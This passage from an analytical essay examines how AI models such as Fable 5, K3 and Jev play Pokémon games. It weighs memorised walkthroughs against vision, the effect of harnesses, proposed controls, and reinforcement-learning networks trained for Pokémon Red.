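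K3 then walked back to the first town and spent nearly an hour around the laboratory and its own house. Eventually it correctly reasoned that the opening events must be over because it already had two Pokémon, but this came a few hundred steps late. K3 had learned the order of the story in training but had no record of its progress through it.

### Did memory do the work of a map?

Hu concluded that Fable 5 took its route from a memorised walkthrough and used vision for the individual moves. If so, it didn't need a minimap because it had already learned the map. As a control, Hu ran the same model in the same harness on a Chinese version of Pokémon Crystal. Fable 5 played 763 steps, with restarts that sent it back to the beginning, and failed three times to cross Route 29, a road near the start of the game, though it had correctly worked out that the player can jump down ledges but not climb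 them. Hu thinks Fable 5 remembered FireRed's region, Kanto, in detail, but Crystal's region, Johto, only in outline.

The control has several weaknesses. The three attempts averaged about 250 steps, including the introduction, while the FireRed run had needed 278 steps to finish its first errand. Three failures on one road still look bad, but Fable 5 didn't have long to recover from them. Crystal's picture is also smaller and coarser than FireRed's, so it was harder to make out with the same vision. The translation is a lesser problem because both games were in Chinese, although the lettering may have been easier to read in one.

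It is also unclear why Fable 5 would remember Johto so much less well, since Crystal is an old and popular game with plenty of guides. Hu reports in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* that the model's memory of Hoenn, the region in Pokémon Sapphire, was as complete as its memory of Kanto. It predicted a fight in a forest before entering it, and earned its first badge at about step 1,110. But its notes called the game "Ruby", the sister version, for the entire run. Fable 5 never checked which version it was playing, though it often left open which version's criminal gang it would meet.

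The FireRed log contains evidence that Fable 5 had not memorised a detailed map. After beating the trainers in Viridian Forest, it needed another 702 steps to reach the next town, more than a third of the run. It caught a Pikachu on the way and may have spent some time training, but a player who knew the forest tile by tile would probably have left sooner. Fable 5 seems to have remembered the errands and the direction of the next town, but not the forest's detailed layout.

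K3 and Fable 5 played the same translated FireRed, so a difference between games can't explain the gap between them. After about 2,000 steps, K3 was halfway through Viridian Forest with no badge, roughly where Fable 5 had been at step 700. K3 had predicted the parcel too, but it didn't know whether the laboratory was to the north or the south. Hu takes the gap as a sign that memory of the map matters a lot. It may, but Fable 5 could also have better vision or make better plans, and K3 lost hundreds of steps to a bad note. K3's run cost only $16.60, so Hu could repeat it several times to see how much luck was involved.

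### A game without a walkthrough

Hu had promised to try a map that the model couldn't have memorised, and *The Brave Wanderer* reports the result. The game was *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*, a fan-made modification of an official game, released in January 2026, in which the player joins Team Rocket, a criminal gang. Fable 5 again had 2,000 steps.

| | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
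| **Progress, in human playing time** | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| **Times the model wrote "blocked"** | 264 | 905 |
| **Records of repeated dialogue** | 6 | 34 |
| **Text written, in tokens** | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| **Updates to the notes** | 68 | 66 |
| **Cost** | $73.50 | $113.44 |

Fable 5 got about a third as far and reported obstacles more than three times as often. It still learned from its mistakes. After losing to another recruit, it wrote a plan for a rematch, trained its team and won. Its notes listed dead ends and, by the end of the run, included a map in its own notation.

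It was much worse at keeping track of places. At step 456 it stood in front of a Pokémon Center and walked past. At step 1,570 it learned that it had to meet a chef in that building, but went back to its base instead. Near the end of the run, it was still guessing where the Pokémon Center was. A minimap like the one in Zhang's early harness would have recorded the location, so a small piece of ordinary code could probably have prevented this failure.

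Hu admits that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of having no walkthrough from the effect of a harder map, since the new game opens in a difficult maze. The harness may have changed as well. *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness* describes how Hu rewrote the rule for keeping notes after the FireRed run, and by the Sapphire run Hu had also removed the advice to press only a few buttons at a time. Hu says the new game used the same harness as FireRed but doesn't give the version. Fable 5 wrote 34 percent more text on Sapphire than on FireRed. If the newer harness caused that increase and Hu also used it for the new game, the unfamiliar game raised the amount of text by only about a third, not by 80 percent.

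The game wasn't completely unfamiliar either. The player's base is a warehouse from the original FireRed, and Hu describes it as the same map. Fable 5 recalled that the original had doors with passwords. Guides to FireRed cover the warehouse, so a model that remembered its layout well should have had less trouble there. Either Fable 5 didn't remember the layout well, or it couldn't match what it remembered to the screen.

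Memorised knowledge confounds every comparison on Red, Blue or FireRed, because all three games take place in Kanto and models remember it to different degrees. Hu found that a small Qwen model, running on a home computer, confused Kanto's starter Pokémon with those of two later regions. Fable 5 knew which patch of grass makes Professor Oak appear. Better recall can therefore look like better planning, as it may have for the later Claude models in Cerulean City. Memory can also hide the value of a harness, since a minimap is less useful to a model that already knows the way.

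Hu's next plan avoids some of these problems. It is to run FireRed itself with the geography rearranged, which would keep the graphics, rules and difficulty roughly the same. As of September 9, 2026, Hu had not listed a result. To test whether memory really replaces a map, an experimenter would need to run one model on both versions, with and without a minimap. With Y again standing for progress, the quantity of interest is

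[Y(minimap, rearranged) − Y(no minimap, rearranged)] − [Y(minimap, official) − Y(no minimap, official)]

The left bracket is how much a minimap helps on the rearranged map, and the right bracket is how much it helps on the official one. If Fable 5 was using its memory in place of a map, the minimap should help more on the rearranged map, and the result should be positive. If the result is about zero, Fable 5 was finding its way on the official map by other means, most likely by looking. A rearranged map can also mislead a model that relies on its memory, so it would be worth adding a new region that resembles nothing in the official games.

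### Jev picks from a list

TypeSafe AI released Jev in September 2026. Unlike with a typical language model, a developer defines the type of decision, and Jev returns an answer with probabilities instead of text (Kumari, 2026, *What is Jev?*). Andrew Boyd, who founded a company that sells a platform for AI agents, had it play Red. It became Champion on September 23, less than a week after it started, according to Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*.

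Jev never saw the screen. The harness gave it a list of options with some facts about each, and it chose the one it rated best. Claude Opus 5 read the game log and changed the options, their wording and the facts whenever Jev got stuck. Boyd's project page lists 474 changes, most of them paired with the failure that prompted them. For example, Jev had walked into the closed entrance of Lorelei, the first of the Elite Four, 53 times, and had used one ladder in Rock Tunnel 124 times in ten minutes. Viewers also sent in tips, some of which helped improve the options.

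Most of the long-run coherence in this run came from outside Jev. The changelog served as the memory, and Opus 5, Boyd and the viewers acted as the critic. Once Opus 5 had changed the list, the correction applied to every later decision, whereas Claude 3.7 could ignore or delete its own note that a passage was closed.

The harness can also make each choice so easy that a poor player gets through. Suppose it turns a stretch of the game into 50 stages, and each decision moves the player one stage forward or back, except at the start, where the player can only go forward. A player who chooses at random needs 50² = 2,500 decisions on average to reach the end, while one who chooses correctly 60 percent of the time needs about 240. Boyd's harness at first asked for a decision about once a second, so the random player would take about 42 minutes and the better one about 4. Mistakes are harder to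 recover from in fights, and Jev did lose to the Champion once and had to beat the Elite Four again.

Nobody has reported a control in which a random chooser plays in Boyd's final harness. If it also finished, Jev's judgement would have contributed little more than speed. Boyd could also restart Jev with the final list of options and make no further changes, as Zhang did with Gemini's second run. That would show whether finishing the game still requires Opus 5 once somebody has found and fixed the failures.

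A second project offers a more direct comparison. Christian Mathiesen, of the software company Frigade, first let Jev choose the buttons itself, and that version "never left Pallet Town", the town where the game begins. He then wrote a harness that reads the game's memory and lists the legal options for Jev to pick from. In *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, Mathiesen says Jev knew where to go only because it had a guide. He is advertising Frigade's guidance software, but the failed version supports his claim. Tom's Hardware later reported at least two successful Jev runs on Red in *Developer trains a small AI on a single RTX 3080 Ti*.

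| | Chooses buttons | Chooses from listed options |
|---|---|---|
| **Jev** | Never left the first town | Finished Red |
| **Claude Fable 5** | Finished FireRed, according to Anthropic | No known run |

Jev's row shows a very large harness effect for one model, although the button run and Boyd's finish come from different projects and Mathiesen doesn't say how long he let the button version run. The left column shows a large difference between models. Fable 5 has to find the door, remember why it was going through it and press the right buttons, and it can do this well enough to earn at least one badge. Fable 5 would presumably finish with listed options too, but that result would hardly distinguish it from Jev.

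Some headline writers missed this difference. Tom's Hardware presented Jev as succeeding where chatbots had stalled for months, citing Opus 4.5's failure to finish Red by January. Opus 4.7 had since finished it, and neither Opus model had a second model rewriting its choices. Jev was cheap, at $1 to $1.70 for 24 hours by Mathiesen's estimate, but Boyd's run also needed Opus 5 to read the logs.

### A network trained for one game

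*Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained on the game itself, which needs neither a general model nor a list of options. In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. The basic network has about two million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its input is a shrunken grey picture of the screen, a small map of visited tiles and some facts about its team and the story. At each step, it presses one of seven buttons.

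The network learned the early game as far as Cerulean City, about 20 percent of the story, but only because the researchers chose the rewards carefully. They gave 2 points for each story event, 0.005 for each new tile, and further points for healing and gaining levels. Without the reward for new tiles, the network reached no milestones. When they made that reward ten times as large, it explored, avoided fights and rarely won the first badge. They also started the game after the parcel errand, which Fable 5 had recited from memory at step 78, because the errand requires the player to backtrack.

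At Bill's house, where an early Claude run got stuck, the player has to do three things in the right order without leaving, which makes it a small test of memory. Of the runs using a version of the network without memory, 71 percent visited the house but only 19 percent finished the errand. With a version that could remember earlier steps, 49 percent reached the city and 48 percent finished.

*Beating Pokemon Red with RL and &lt;10M Parameters* (2025) announced a system that completed Red with fewer than ten million parameters. One commenter objected that its rewards seemed to encode knowledge of difficult places such as the Safari Zone, and so "smuggles in" outside intelligence. The objection is fair and resembles the one against Boyd's options. The knowledge enters during training rather than play, so the finished network can press the buttons without anyone revising its choices. However,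 it can play only the game its developers prepared it for.
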